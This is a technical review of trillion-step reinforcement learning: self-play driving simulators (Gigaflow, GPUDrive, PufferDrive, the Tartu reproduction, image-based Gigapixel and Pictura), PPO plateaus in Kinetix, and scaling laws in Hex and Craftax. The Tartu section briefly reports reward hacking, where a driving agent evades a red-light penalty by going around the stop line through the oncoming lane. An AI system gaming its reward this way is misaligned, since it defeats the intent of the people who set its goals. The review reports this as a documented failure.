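With learning included, the system processes about 1.2 million steps per second. Each step simulates 0.3 seconds of driving, so this is 360,000 times faster than real time. The full run covered 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on eight A100s. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues put the cost at under $5 per million km, which comes to about $8,000 for the whole run. OpenAI Five trained at a little over half this rate on a large cluster, though with a far larger network. Gigaflow's networks have six million parameters, split evenly between choosing actions and estimating future reward.

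Such a reliable policy also exposes bugs in the simulator. As crashes became rare, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that coding errors and faulty map data caused most of those that remained. The simulator counted some vehicles as having left the road because they touched gaps of less than a millimetre between lanes. The team repeatedly trained policies, watched videos of their failures and fixed the simulator.

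### Discarding uninformative steps

Most driving is uneventful. On a clear, straight road, an agent's reward is almost exactly what its network predicted, so the step barely changes the policy. Gigaflow identifies such steps by their advantage, an estimate of how much better or worse an action turned out than expected. Before each round of updates, it averages the largest advantage in the batch with those of earlier rounds and discards every step whose advantage is less than 1% of that average. This removes about 80% of all steps.

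Filtering raised throughput from 0.53 million to 1.2 million steps per second by reducing the time spent on learning. With the published settings, the eight GPUs process about two million steps per second during learning and PPO goes over the data three times, so learning from every step would take about 1.5 microseconds per step, nearly three quarters of the total time. Filtering keeps only a fifth of the steps, which cuts this to 0.3 microseconds. By this estimate, an infinitely fast simulator without filtering would have sped up training by at most about 1.4 times, compared with 2.3 times for filtering.

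Filtering also produced a better final policy. In shorter runs, the version without it levelled off at a clearly lower score on one benchmark and missed the time limit on up to 5% of its goals. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest that filtering could help wherever collecting data takes less compute than learning from it.

### Results on outside benchmarks

The team tested the policy on three benchmarks without further training. CARLA is an open-source simulator with detailed towns. Its driving score, out of 100, combines the share of the route completed with penalties for violations. The policy scored 93, 99 and 92 on three sets of routes, while the best earlier program, a hand-designed driver with the same access to exact positions, scored 90, 92 and 83. On nuPlan, which starts from recorded real traffic, the policy scored 93.8 against 92.2 for the previous best. On Waymax, a simulator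 that uses recordings from the self-driving company Waymo, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The team reviewed the collisions and judged that five were the policy's fault and avoidable.

Gigaflow's training maps were stretched, sheared and mirrored versions of CARLA's towns, so the CARLA result is a weaker test of driving on unfamiliar roads than the nuPlan and Waymo results, where the roads were new to the policy.

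Training for a trillion steps produced skills that shorter training had not. In one test, an obstacle closed all but one lane of a highway. After 100 million steps, the vehicles swerved out of their lanes and crashed. After a billion, only vehicles close to the open lane got through, and after 10 billion, those in the farthest lane sometimes did too. After 100 billion, all of them got through reliably. A harder test, with three streams of traffic merging into one, took the full trillion steps.

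In the best-known result, the policy drove more than 3 million km on average between incidents, meaning collisions or departures from the road. American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, but the two figures measure different things. In the simulated test, every vehicle used the same policy with its most cautious settings. The test had at most 50 vehicles per map and none of the random disturbances used in training, and vehicles made decisions 15 times per second instead of about three. Each vehicle also treated itself and the others as slightly larger than they were, which left a safety margin. The result shows that copies of the policy can share the road almost without accidents, but it is much weaker evidence of how the policy would do among human drivers.

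### Shorter scenes and smaller budgets

GPUDrive, another GPU simulator, takes its scenes from Waymo's recordings instead of using random starting positions on a map. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) used it to train agents on 10,000 of these scenes. Each agent started where a real road user had started and had nine seconds to reach that road user's final position. It was rewarded for getting there and penalised each time it collided or left the road.

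Training a network of only about 50,000 parameters took between one and two billion steps, or 24 hours on one A100. On 10,000 new scenes, the agents reached 99.8% of their goals, collided 0.44% of the time and left the road 0.31% of the time. Leading models that imitate recorded human driving collide in 5–6% of scenes, but they have the harder task of moving as people do, while the self-play agents only had to arrive safely.

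The task needed about a thousandth of Gigaflow's training, probably because nine-second scenes require little planning. At the top speed of PufferDrive 2.0, PufferLib's driving simulator, that training would take one to two hours instead of a day. PufferDrive reaches 300,000 steps per second on one GPU, about twice Gigaflow's speed, but with a much smaller network. At that speed, a trillion steps would still take 39 days.

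### A reproduction attempt in Tartu

In August 2026, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen at the University of Tartu in Estonia published *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, an attempt to get similar results with PufferDrive. They want to run a self-play policy on a real car in Tartu, so they trained on a detailed map of the city instead of CARLA's towns. They tested two networks of about 600,000 parameters each, a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. One, a Deep Sets network, summarises each list of objects separately, as Gigaflow's does. The other, a Transformer, can relate every object to every other.

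Each network trained for 8 to 10 days on one Nvidia B200 GPU. At ten steps per simulated second, the Deep Sets network collected 630 years of driving, or about 200 billion steps, and the Transformer collected 57 years, or about 18 billion steps. Both scored well below Gigaflow.

| Benchmark (higher is better) | Gigaflow | Tartu, Deep Sets | Tartu, Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, official test routes | 93 | 30 | 29 |
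| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 27 | 17 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 18 | 23 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 93.6 | 96.4 |

The map, networks, rewards and amount of training experience all changed at once, so this was not a strict replication, and the results cannot show which change mattered most. Lack of training experience is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the Transformer had an eleventh of the Deep Sets network's experience and still did better on Waymax and completed more of the CARLA routes.

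Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of the failures and found that about 84% of 110 red-light violations by the Transformer came from a difference in rules. Their simulator penalises a car for touching the stop line while the light is red, whereas CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the intersection when the light changes. The other 16% were reward hacking, in which an agent avoids a penalty in a way the designers did not intend. The stop line covered only the lane that entered the intersection, so the car drove around it through the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues do not know why Gigaflow's policy rarely ran red lights in CARLA, even though its red-light rule seems to have been much the same as theirs.

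The stop-sign violations have a clearer cause, which is that the Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs and the team did not penalise crossing either. In 62% of the 117 violations they reviewed, the car had no other vehicle to yield to. In 14%, the car failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

Further tests on the Tartu map showed which traffic rules the policy had learned without a specific reward. It changed into the correct lane before turning in 127 of 128 cases. When two cars approached an intersection on a collision course, they never collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road. Hiding the yield lines changed who gave way in only one of 63 cases. The policy stopped for 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crosswalk and yielded to 85% of those already crossing, usually by passing behind them.

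Two copies of a policy can avoid each other under any consistent convention, even one that gives priority to the side road, where a human driver would expect to wait. Nothing in self-play favours human conventions unless the rewards or the training data include them. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, call the conventions that can result "effective but alien" and add a small amount of human driving data to training.

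The simplified physics also let early Tartu agents take sharp bends at speeds no real car could manage, so the team added a limit on tyre grip. They had to randomly vary how strongly the car responded to steering and acceleration as well. Without that variation, the policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where the cars handle differently.

### Driving from camera images

All these policies receive exact positions and speeds, which a real car has to estimate from its sensors. Some also receive information about vehicles that no driver could see, such as one behind a building. Two projects from 2026 instead give their policies simple images that show road users as coloured boxes and lanes as painted strips.

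The first is Gigapixel, which adds a GPU renderer to PufferDrive. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, report up to 50,000 steps per second on one GPU. With the large networks that process images in self-driving research, however, choosing actions and learning take longer than rendering, and reinforcement learning may need billions of steps. They therefore use self-play DAgger, a version of an older method called Dataset Aggregation, in which a student learns by imitating a teacher:

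1. PPO trains the teacher, a network of 2.7 million parameters that receives lists instead of images, for 25 billion steps of self-play.
2. The student drives every vehicle in Gigapixel, using only the images.
3. At each moment, the program copies the current scene and lets the teacher drive every vehicle in the copy for a short time. The student learns to plan the path that the teacher took.

Because the student is driving, its own mistakes get it into difficult situations, and the teacher shows it how to recover. A student trained only on recordings of good driving rarely encounters such situations. In Gigapixel, plain imitation of the teacher stopped improving after about 100 million steps, while self-play DAgger kept improving.

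With a small image network, self-play DAgger reached a driving score of 60 in about 3,000 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning from images. This comparison excludes the teacher's 25 billion steps, but each of those takes far less compute, and one teacher can train many students. The full-size students trained for only 150 million steps.

Rowe and colleagues then adapted the students to real camera images. They paired real photographs with Gigapixel drawings of the same scenes and retrained only the part of the network that processes images. On HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator built from real scenes, their best student scored 38.5. The same network scored 35.7 when trained to imitate human drivers, and 38.1 when the imitation training included extra data on recovering from mistakes. On NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark based on real camera recordings, the student scored 50.1, compared with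 48.3 for plain imitation and 54.7 for imitation with the extra data. The self-play student did worse in HUGSIM's most aggressive traffic, where it often yielded and got stuck. Its collisions averaged 1.95 metres per second, compared with 5.27 for the imitator.

### Learning without a teacher

A teacher that receives the positions of road users hidden behind buildings may speed up at a blind corner because its input shows that nobody is coming. The student then learns to do the same without being able to check that the road is clear. Rowe and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. *Pictura* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids it by training on images from the start with ordinary PPO.

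The simulator draws four small camera views per vehicle, each 96 by 54 pixels, and can render for up to 500,000 vehicles per second on one Nvidia H100. The renderer uses the GPU's general computing cores, which also run the neural network, instead of its dedicated graphics hardware. Recent data-centre GPUs have less graphics hardware and more computing power. Moving from an A100 to an H100 made this renderer 1.5 times faster but slowed a version that used the graphics hardware.

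In a timing test on one GPU, rendering took about 10% of each training cycle. Larger images slowed training mainly because the network took longer to process them. At 384 by 216 pixels, the network's computation took about two thirds of the cycle and rendering took 11%. On 32 H100s, training ran at about 1.3 million steps per second with the standard images and 284,000 with the larger ones.

Yin and colleagues trained their policy, Alberti, for 50 billion steps and compared it with two policies that received lists. One had the same inputs as Gigaflow's policy, and the other lacked a few inputs that a camera cannot supply, such as the speed of other vehicles. The table shows results on the training towns at normal traffic density and on road layouts from Waymo's recordings, redrawn in Pictura's style.

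| | Lists, as in Gigaflow | Reduced lists | Alberti (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training towns: vehicles with an at-fault collision | 4.3% | 3.7% | 6.0% |
| Training towns: vehicles that ran a red light | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| Training towns: km per infraction | 33.5 | 27.0 | 11.6 |
| Waymo layouts: vehicles with an at-fault collision | 1.5% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| Waymo layouts: goals reached | 72% | 59% | 86% |

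Alberti did worse on familiar roads, largely because of red lights, which take up only a few pixels in its images. It did better than both on the new layouts. Yin and colleagues think this is because the drawings look much the same on familiar and new roads, while the numbers in the lists, such as lane spacing, differ. All the images came from the same renderer, so the test does not measure how Alberti would handle real photographs.

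All of the distances are far below Gigaflow's 3 million km. These policies trained on a twentieth as much experience and drove in denser traffic, and running a red light counted as an infraction.

The images also changed how the policy drove. Removing a completely hidden road user from a scene changed the list-based policy's behaviour but not Alberti's. When nobody was hidden behind a blind corner, the list-based policy accelerated, while Alberti stayed slow.

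Neither project shows whether using a teacher is better than training directly. Direct training was computationally feasible for Alberti partly because its network is small, whereas Rowe and colleagues wanted to train the much larger networks that drive from real images. Nobody has compared the two methods with the same network and benchmark.

### The price of a more realistic world

The speeds below include learning. They come from several generations of GPU, so small differences mean little.

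| System | Policy input | Approximate training steps per second per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| PufferDrive 2.0 | lists | up to 300,000 |
| Tartu, Deep Sets | lists | 230,000–290,000 |
| Gigaflow | lists | 150,000 |
| Gigapixel | images | up to 50,000 |
| Pictura | images | 41,000 |
| Tartu, Transformer | lists | 21,000–26,000 |
| GPUDrive self-play study | lists | 12,000–23,000 |

Even simple images reduce throughput, and the two Tartu runs show that a more complicated network does too. At Pictura's rate, a trillion steps would take about 6,800 GPU-hours on H100s, compared with the 1,900 that Gigaflow used on older chips. That is expensive but feasible. But Gigapixel renders about a thousand times faster than the photorealistic HUGSIM, so a trillion steps in a photorealistic world would probably take millions of GPU-hours.

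Better physics and more varied road users would probably take less compute. Gigaflow models a pedestrian as a very small vehicle that obeys the same equations as a truck. *SHRED* (2026) describes a self-play system that gives vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists their own dynamics, rewards and goals. Gigaflow also trained only on synthetic maps, according to *TerraZero* (2026).

Gigaflow's developers tested their policy only in simulation and caution against claims about the physical world until someone transfers such a policy to a real car. The Tartu group plans to do this but considers its policy's collision rate still too high. The remaining work it lists includes longer training, larger networks, better rewards for obeying traffic rules, and a simulator with hidden objects and sensor errors.

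## Kinetix: a trillion steps and the plateau that came first

Gigaflow's driving policy kept gaining skills for a trillion steps, but in Kinetix, a two-dimensional physics world with a nearly endless supply of different tasks, standard PPO stopped improving after about five billion. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, attribute this plateau to policy updates that are too large for the amount of experience they are based on. By running a million copies of the world at once, they trained past the plateau to a trillion steps.

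### One rule and endless tasks

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman et al., 2024) builds every task, or level, from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. The agent controls all the motors and thrusters, and has to make a green shape touch a blue one while keeping it away from red ones. Levels with this goal can be walking robots, pinball tables or lunar landers. The agent gets a reward of 1 for success, −1 if green touches red, and a small reward for moving green closer to blue.

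A generator makes random levels in three sizes. Small ones have at most one joint and one thruster, and large ones up to six joints and two thrusters. The generator rejects levels that are solved when the agent does nothing, but it cannot detect impossible ones. A method called SFL therefore runs the current policy on thousands of levels and records the success rate p on each. It then favours levels with a high value of p × (1 − p), which is zero if the agent always wins or always loses and highest if it wins half the time. Matthews and colleagues also designed 74 levels by hand to test how well an agent trained only on random levels performs on unseen tasks.

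The physics engine, Jax2D, runs the same instructions for every scene, so a GPU can simulate a walker and a pinball table side by side. This requires it to compute a possible collision between every pair of shapes, even though most are not touching. On one Nvidia L40S GPU, the engine alone reached 9 million steps per second on medium-sized scenes. Training the general agent was far slower, at about 40,000 steps per second on small levels (7 hours per billion steps) and 20,000 on large ones (14 hours). The network probably took most of the training time.

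After 5 billion steps, the agent solved most of the small hand-made levels, which it had never seen before. It solved fewer medium ones, and progress on large ones was slow and uneven. The varied practice also helped with exploration. In one level, a car has to back away from its goal to gain enough speed to jump a gap. An agent that trained only on this level never reached the goal in a billion steps. The general agent reached it in about 5% of its first attempts, and a little extra training made it reliable. This happened on only two of the 74 levels.

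In a longer run on large levels, the solve rate was still rising, and Matthews and colleagues expected more training to help. But when Beukman and colleagues ran the standard setup for longer, its solve rate levelled off and then began to fall.

### The outer loop and the inner loop

Beukman and colleagues divide PPO's training cycle into two nested loops. Each pass through the outer loop collects one rollout batch and moves the policy once, and the inner loop makes that move through a series of small gradient updates. With the standard Kinetix settings, 2,048 parallel environments run for 256 steps each, producing a batch of 524,288 steps. The inner loop splits this batch into 32 minibatches of 16,384 steps and goes over them eight times, making 256 gradient updates.

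They treat each pass through the outer loop as one step of noisy gradient descent. The step size is how far the policy moves between one rollout and the next. The noise comes from the rollout batch, which is only a sample of what the policy might experience.

### A worked example with x²

Gradient descent can find the minimum of x² by repeatedly subtracting from x the gradient, 2x, multiplied by a step size. With a step size of 0.1, x goes from 1 to 0.8 and then 0.64. With a step size of 0.9, x goes from 1 to −0.8 and then 0.64, so it jumps over the minimum every time but approaches it just as fast.

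Random noise in the gradient makes the two behave differently. Each update now also moves x by the step size times the noise, so the larger step size scatters x much more widely. Beukman and colleagues demonstrate this with 50 numbers instead of one, adding noise with a standard deviation of 3/√50 to each component of the gradient. If α is the step size and V the average squared distance from the minimum, one update changes V to

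(1 − 2α)² × V + 9α²

V stops changing when it reaches 9α / (4 × (1 − α)). The table shows the typical distance, the square root of V, for the three step sizes in the demonstration and a starting distance of 100.

| Step size | After 30 updates | After 300 updates | After 3,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.003 | 83 | 16 | 0.08 |

With a step size of 0.9, the process keeps making large moves but never gets closer than about 4.5. The smallest step size is the worst choice for 300 updates and the best for 3,000, so the best step size depends on the budget.

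Averaging 100 gradient estimates per update also lowers the plateau, because it makes the noise ten times smaller. With a step size of 0.9, the plateau falls from 4.5 to 0.45. The equivalent in PPO is a larger rollout batch.

### PPO-EWMA, a way to set the outer step

Testing the analogy requires changing the outer step without changing the data collection. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021) had already developed a way to do this in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*. They noticed that PPO uses the policy that collected the batch for two purposes. It uses that policy to correct statistically for the data coming from a slightly older policy than the one in training, and as the anchor for the 20% limit on changes in an action's probability. The correction only works with the policy that collected the data, but any recent policy can be the anchor.

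Their variant, PPO-EWMA, uses an exponentially weighted moving average of the network's parameters as the anchor. After every gradient update,

anchor = β × anchor + (1 − β) × current parameters

The average age of the anchor, in gradient updates, is 1/(1 − β) − 1, which Beukman and colleagues call the centre of mass. If β is 1024/1025, the anchor is on average 1,024 updates old. An older anchor makes the outer step smaller, because the policy has to stay close to where it was, say, 1,000 updates ago instead of ten.

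Standard PPO replaces its anchor only when the inner loop ends. With 256 updates per loop, the anchor is about 128 updates old on average. Adding more copies of the environment at the same minibatch size makes the inner loop longer and the anchor older, so the policy changes more slowly for each step of experience.

Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman also tested the separation on the Procgen games by training on old data. Even a short delay made ordinary PPO worse. With a recent anchor and the right correction, performance barely dropped until the data were about eight rounds old, or more than 500,000 steps. A lag of about eight policy versions had significantly slowed the training of OpenAI's Dota 2 agents, and the old anchor may have caused some of that slowdown.

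### Stalled runs that start learning again

Beukman and colleagues ran most of their tests on a simpler task in the same physics engine. One policy had to move 512 randomly generated robots to a goal and was scored on its average success rate. Most runs lasted a billion steps, with five random seeds per setting.

A centre of mass of 256 worked best. With 4,096, the success rate was still climbing slowly when the budget ran out. With 8, it soon levelled off well below the best result. On the plateau, the policy was still changing a lot between rollouts and its gradients were large, as in the x² example with a step size of 0.9. If the policy had settled on a poor strategy, it would have been changing very little.

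The team then resumed a stalled run with the anchor's centre of mass raised from 16 to 256. The agent started improving immediately and reached the same level as one trained at 256 throughout. Lowering the centre of mass from 256 to 16 made a good agent fall back to the lower plateau. The stalled network must therefore still have been able to learn, and the simulator must still have been supplying useful experience.

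Tuning the learning rate, which controls the inner loop, did not have the same effect. Beukman and colleagues tried five values from 0.00001 to 0.003, each held constant and also reduced to zero over the run. With a centre of mass of 8, none came close to the result with a better anchor age. The best learning rate was about the same for every anchor age.

The claim that the two settings are not interchangeable holds for the robot task but only partly for Kinetix. With 8,192 copies, a learning rate five times lower than the standard one did avoid the early plateau on Kinetix, presumably because a small enough learning rate also limits how far the policy can move in one round. But training was then too slow to be practical.

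More passes over each batch also made plateaus more likely when the anchor was weak, because each pass moves the policy further using the same sample. Larger rollout batches allowed larger outer steps, as the analogy predicts. The batch-size test compared agents after equal numbers of policy updates, so agents with larger batches had also trained on more experience.

The team combined batch size and step size in one number by dividing the number of environment steps in a batch by the updated policy's KL divergence from the policy that collected the batch. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. A low ratio means the policy changes a lot based on little experience. With budgets from 100 million to 10 billion steps, agents with a low ratio stalled early, and those with a very high ratio learned too slowly to finish within the budget. The best ratio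 rose with the budget, so settings tuned on short runs may cause a plateau in a long one.

### The recipe

Adding copies raises this ratio because each batch holds more experience and the anchor gets older. The recipe keeps the learning rate and minibatch size fixed and increases the number of minibatches in proportion to the number of copies. Going from 2,048 to 16,384 copies, for example, raises the minibatches per pass from 32 to 256.

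In tests on the robot task with 64 to 16,384 copies, this worked more reliably than enlarging the minibatches. Larger minibatches at the same learning rate hurt the runs with few copies. The usual correction, scaling the learning rate with the square root of the minibatch size, helped, but Beukman and colleagues recommend it only when small minibatches leave the GPU partly idle.

Beukman and colleagues also applied the recipe to five robot-hand and arm tasks in Isaac Gym, using the published code for a rival method called SAPG. That code ran 24,576 copies of the environment, and they changed only the minibatch size, from 98,304 steps to 16,384. PPO did much better on all five tasks, SAPG improved too, and the gap between them narrowed.

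In earlier Isaac Gym tests, humanoids trained with more than 4,096 copies walked worse. Those tests kept the total batch size fixed, so adding copies shortened the rollouts. Here, the rollout length stays fixed and the batch grows with the number of copies.

### A million copies

The largest Kinetix runs used 1,048,576 copies of the environment, 512 times the standard number, spread over 128 GPUs. Each round collected 268 million steps, so a trillion steps took about 3,700 rounds, fewer than the 9,500 that the standard setup needs to collect 5 billion.

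| | Standard setup | Strict recipe | Actual large run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel copies | 2,048 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| Minibatches per pass | 32 | 16,384 | 1,024 |
| Steps per minibatch | 16,384 | 16,384 | 262,144 |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.0002 |

The largest run departed slightly from the recipe. The existing code could not split the batch into more than 8,192 minibatches, and even that many left the GPUs underused, so the run used 1,024 larger minibatches and a learning rate four times higher. A version with 8,192 minibatches learned slightly more from each step, but the difference shrank as training went on. A version with the original 32 minibatches did much worse on small and medium levels and ran out of memory on large ones.

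Beukman and colleagues measured the solve rate on a fixed set of random levels. With a million copies, it kept rising up to a trillion steps and ended far above the standard setup's. The gain was greatest on large levels, while 65,536 copies seemed to be enough on small ones. The solve rate on large levels stayed below about half, partly because many random levels can't be solved. Results on the hand-made levels followed the same trend but were much noisier, and even the best agents solved only about a quarter of the large ones.

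At the speeds Matthews and colleagues measured on one L40S GPU, a trillion steps would take 7,000 GPU-hours on small levels and 14,000 on large ones. That is two to five days on 128 GPUs, or 10 to 19 months on one. Gigaflow needed about 1,900 GPU-hours for its trillion steps.

The larger runs also searched through far more levels for useful ones, up to 4 million at a time instead of 12,288. To test whether this explained the gain, the team gave an 8,192-copy run a larger search and more storage for good levels, but it still stalled. Using PPO-EWMA with an old anchor did delay the plateau at 8,192 copies. So part of the improvement comes from smaller outer steps alone, which do not require a hundred GPUs. The extra hardware mainly lets a run take those small steps and still finish in days. A single GPU could also emulate a million copies by storing experience from many rollouts before each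 update, but it would need a lot of storage and time.

The comparison has some gaps. Runs with fewer copies were slower and stopped earlier, so there is no trillion-step run with 65,536 copies to compare with the million-copy run. Each setting had three random seeds. The two papers also list different limits on how far an action's probability can move, 0.02 in the original Kinetix paper and 0.2 in the later one. One figure may be a misprint, but if both are correct, the standard setup took larger outer steps in the later tests, which would have made a plateau more likely.

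### Loss of plasticity

A common explanation for plateaus is loss of plasticity, a network's declining ability to learn new things as training goes on. Matthews and colleagues saw a possible sign of it in Kinetix. An agent that trained on small levels, then medium ones, then small ones again got worse at medium levels during the last stage. This was a single run, and the agent may have forgotten what it had learned rather than lost plasticity.

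The resumed runs count against this explanation, at least on the robot task, because an agent whose network could no longer learn would not have recovered as soon as the anchor changed. The timing doesn't fit well either, since Kinetix agents stalled after billions of steps, whereas *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that plasticity loss is greatest very early in training. But its experiments used a different kind of algorithm on simulated walking and running tasks, so the comparison is loose.

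For PPO with continuous actions, the two explanations may overlap. The policy chooses an average action and adds random variation with standard deviation σ, and σ often shrinks during training. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) prove in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that, under fairly mild assumptions, gradients then grow at least in proportion to 1/σ. The curvature of the training objective grows roughly as 1/σ², so a learning rate that was safe early on becomes too large. They conclude that smaller steps should soften the eventual collapse in performance but cannot rule it out.

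Large gradients on a plateau could therefore indicate either problem. Shrinking σ cannot explain the Kinetix plateau, because the agents there only switch motors and thrusters on or off, but it may matter more for robot hands and legs. Grieco and colleagues add that researchers still disagree about what causes loss of plasticity, and many proposed causes have counter-examples.

Park (2026), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling*, reconciles the two views by changing the batch size during training. Early on, the policy changes quickly, and small batches let the network keep up. Later it changes little, and larger batches reduce the noise. Park's method measures how often the old and new policies prefer different actions, and lengthens the rollouts as this becomes rarer. On Atari games, it worked best with both larger networks and larger batches. The algorithm was not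 PPO, but the result suggests that a million copies may be wasteful at the start of a run. Beukman and colleagues kept their batch size fixed, so they did not test this.

### Poor exploration

Another explanation, from *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that PPO gains less and less from more copies because a single policy keeps producing similar attempts. SAPG tries to solve this by training several policies at once. The Isaac Gym tests suggest that some of PPO's apparent weakness there came from the oversized minibatches, but SAPG kept some of its lead, so variety probably matters too.

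Variety may also account for part of the gain in Kinetix, where nearly every copy runs a different level, so a million copies provide both more experience and much more varied experience than 2,048. In most simulators, every copy runs the same task, and even thousands of copies can be too similar, as in *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. The improvement from PPO-EWMA at 8,192 copies suggests that variety does not explain all of the gain, but nobody has separated the two effects at a million copies.

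*The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) studied a related choice in PPO, whether to run more copies of the environment or longer rollouts. For a fixed amount of data, more copies tended to work better. Beukman and colleagues varied the amount of data and found that collecting more per round helps.

Their main experiments all used tasks that give the agent frequent feedback on its progress. A smaller outer step does not help an agent that has never found a reward, such as the car that had to back away from its goal. The plateaus in Factoriax and Montezuma's Revenge may therefore have other causes, and a million copies might not end them. According to the power law for compute budgets, a network that is too small can also cause a plateau. Network size probably did not stop the standard Kinetix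 agent, since the larger runs seem to have used the same network and went well past its plateau.

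## Hex, StarPilot and Craftax: predicting what more compute will buy

The trillion-step Kinetix run took thousands of GPU-hours, and nobody could have predicted how well its agent would do. Scaling laws are meant to make such predictions possible without doing the full run. Researchers train many small agents, fit a formula to the results and extrapolate to larger runs. This takes hundreds or thousands of training runs, so in reinforcement learning it depends on fast simulators. Hilton and colleagues fitted such a law, but their measure of performance cannot be used to forecast scores. An earlier study of the board game Hex and a later study of the single-player games StarPilot and Craftax made forecasts and checked them.

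### Hex on growing boards

In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, chose it because the rules are easy to program on a GPU and because a larger board makes the game harder without changing anything else. Jones trained the agents with AlphaZero, the self-play and search method that Neumann and Gros also used. Before each move, the program searches possible continuations, and the network learns to imitate the search's choice.

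Jones ran both the game and the search on the GPU, so one card played about 32,000 games at once. A network with about 500,000 parameters was enough for perfect play on a 9 × 9 board. Evaluating a position with it took about 500,000 FLOPs, compared with 2 billion for a Go network trained by others. Training an agent to near-perfect play on that board took just under three hours on an RTX 2080 Ti. Training all of the study's roughly 200 agents, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, took about 500 GPU-hours.

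Jones saved copies of the agents during training, had them play one another, and used the results to give each copy an Elo rating. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins, with a gap of 400 points meaning odds of ten to one. Zero on Jones's scale is perfect play, which an existing program, MoHex, can manage on boards up to 9 × 9.

On every board, the best rating available for a given amount of compute stayed flat at the level of random play, then rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and levelled off at perfect play. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven, so a 9 × 9 board needed roughly 120,000 times as much as a 3 × 3 board. Jones fitted a formula for these curves to the smaller boards only and used it to predict the larger ones. The prediction error shrank quickly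 with each small board added to the fit.

Jones summarises the slope by saying that an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time, although 500 points per tenfold increase implies closer to 70%. In a very simple model, each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins, so a player with twice the compute also wins two thirds of the time. Perhaps Hex agents collect strategies in the same way, but Jones treats the match as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

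An agent can also use compute while it plays, by searching more positions before each move. With ten times more training compute, an agent could reach the same rating with about 15 times less compute during play, down to the point of no search at all. Jones had thought that improving play through search took much less compute than improving it through training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. A search has to improve only the current move, while training has to improve play in every position. Because training happens once and search happens at every move, heavier training reduces total compute for an agent that will play a lot.

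*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of playing strength, so Jones's straight line is a power law. Jones had half expected performance to jump suddenly when agents discovered a key insight, but found no such jumps. That smoothness might be peculiar to Hex, which has very simple rules.

### Craftax, a game built for long runs

Craftax has far more complicated rules. It is based on Crafter, a two-dimensional simplification of Minecraft in which the player gathers materials, makes tools, fights monsters and tries not to starve. Agents trained in Crafter at only about 1,600 steps per second, and its standard test allowed each agent a million steps.

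In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) rewrote Crafter in JAX and trained agents on it at about 400,000 steps per second on one RTX 4090. A PPO agent earned 90% of the maximum reward after a billion steps, which took 51 minutes. Training at this speed made the game too easy to be useful, so they built a harder one on top of it.

Craftax has nine floors of caves, dungeons and monsters, and 65 achievements worth 1 to 8 points each, for a total of 226. One of the designers, who knew the rules thoroughly, needed about five hours of play to complete them all for the first time. Agents train at up to 267,000 steps per second, so a billion steps take about an hour. A person playing at five steps per second would need six years for the same number.

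Some of that speed comes from computing fewer restarts. Batched simulators usually compute a restart for every copy at every step, whether or not the copy needs one. In Craftax a restart means generating nine new floors, so Matthews and colleagues generate only one new world for every 16 copies and give the new worlds to copies that have just finished. Some copies get the same world if more finish at once than there are new worlds, but the researchers calculate that this would almost never happen. The change roughly doubled the speed.

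At first, PPO learned only the basic achievements and some of the intermediate ones. Three methods that give extra reward for exploring did not help, and one lowered performance. Training the best agent for 10 billion steps instead of one billion barely improved it. Later in 2024, Gautier Hamon released *transformerXL_PPO_JAX*, which trains a transformer with 5 million parameters. Its agent was the first to reach the third floor, and training for a billion steps took about 6.5 hours on an A100. In November 2025, *Multi-Agent Craftax* still listed this agent as the best, with an average of 18% of the maximum reward.

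Even the easier game is still hard for agents after long training. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026), a PPO agent trained for 100 billion steps on the JAX version of Crafter. Its improvement began to slow after about 10 billion steps, and the checkpoint from that point found a diamond in only 35% of episodes.

### How Zheng and colleagues fitted their laws

In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues published a study on predicting the best settings, the best network size and the resulting performance of a large run before starting it. The study covers Craftax and StarPilot, the side-scrolling shooter that Hilton and colleagues had also used.

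They count training compute as

C = M × D

where D is the number of frames and M is the number of FLOPs the network uses per frame, including learning. One frame here is one environment step. M, not the parameter count, serves as the measure of network size, since image-processing networks use each parameter many times.

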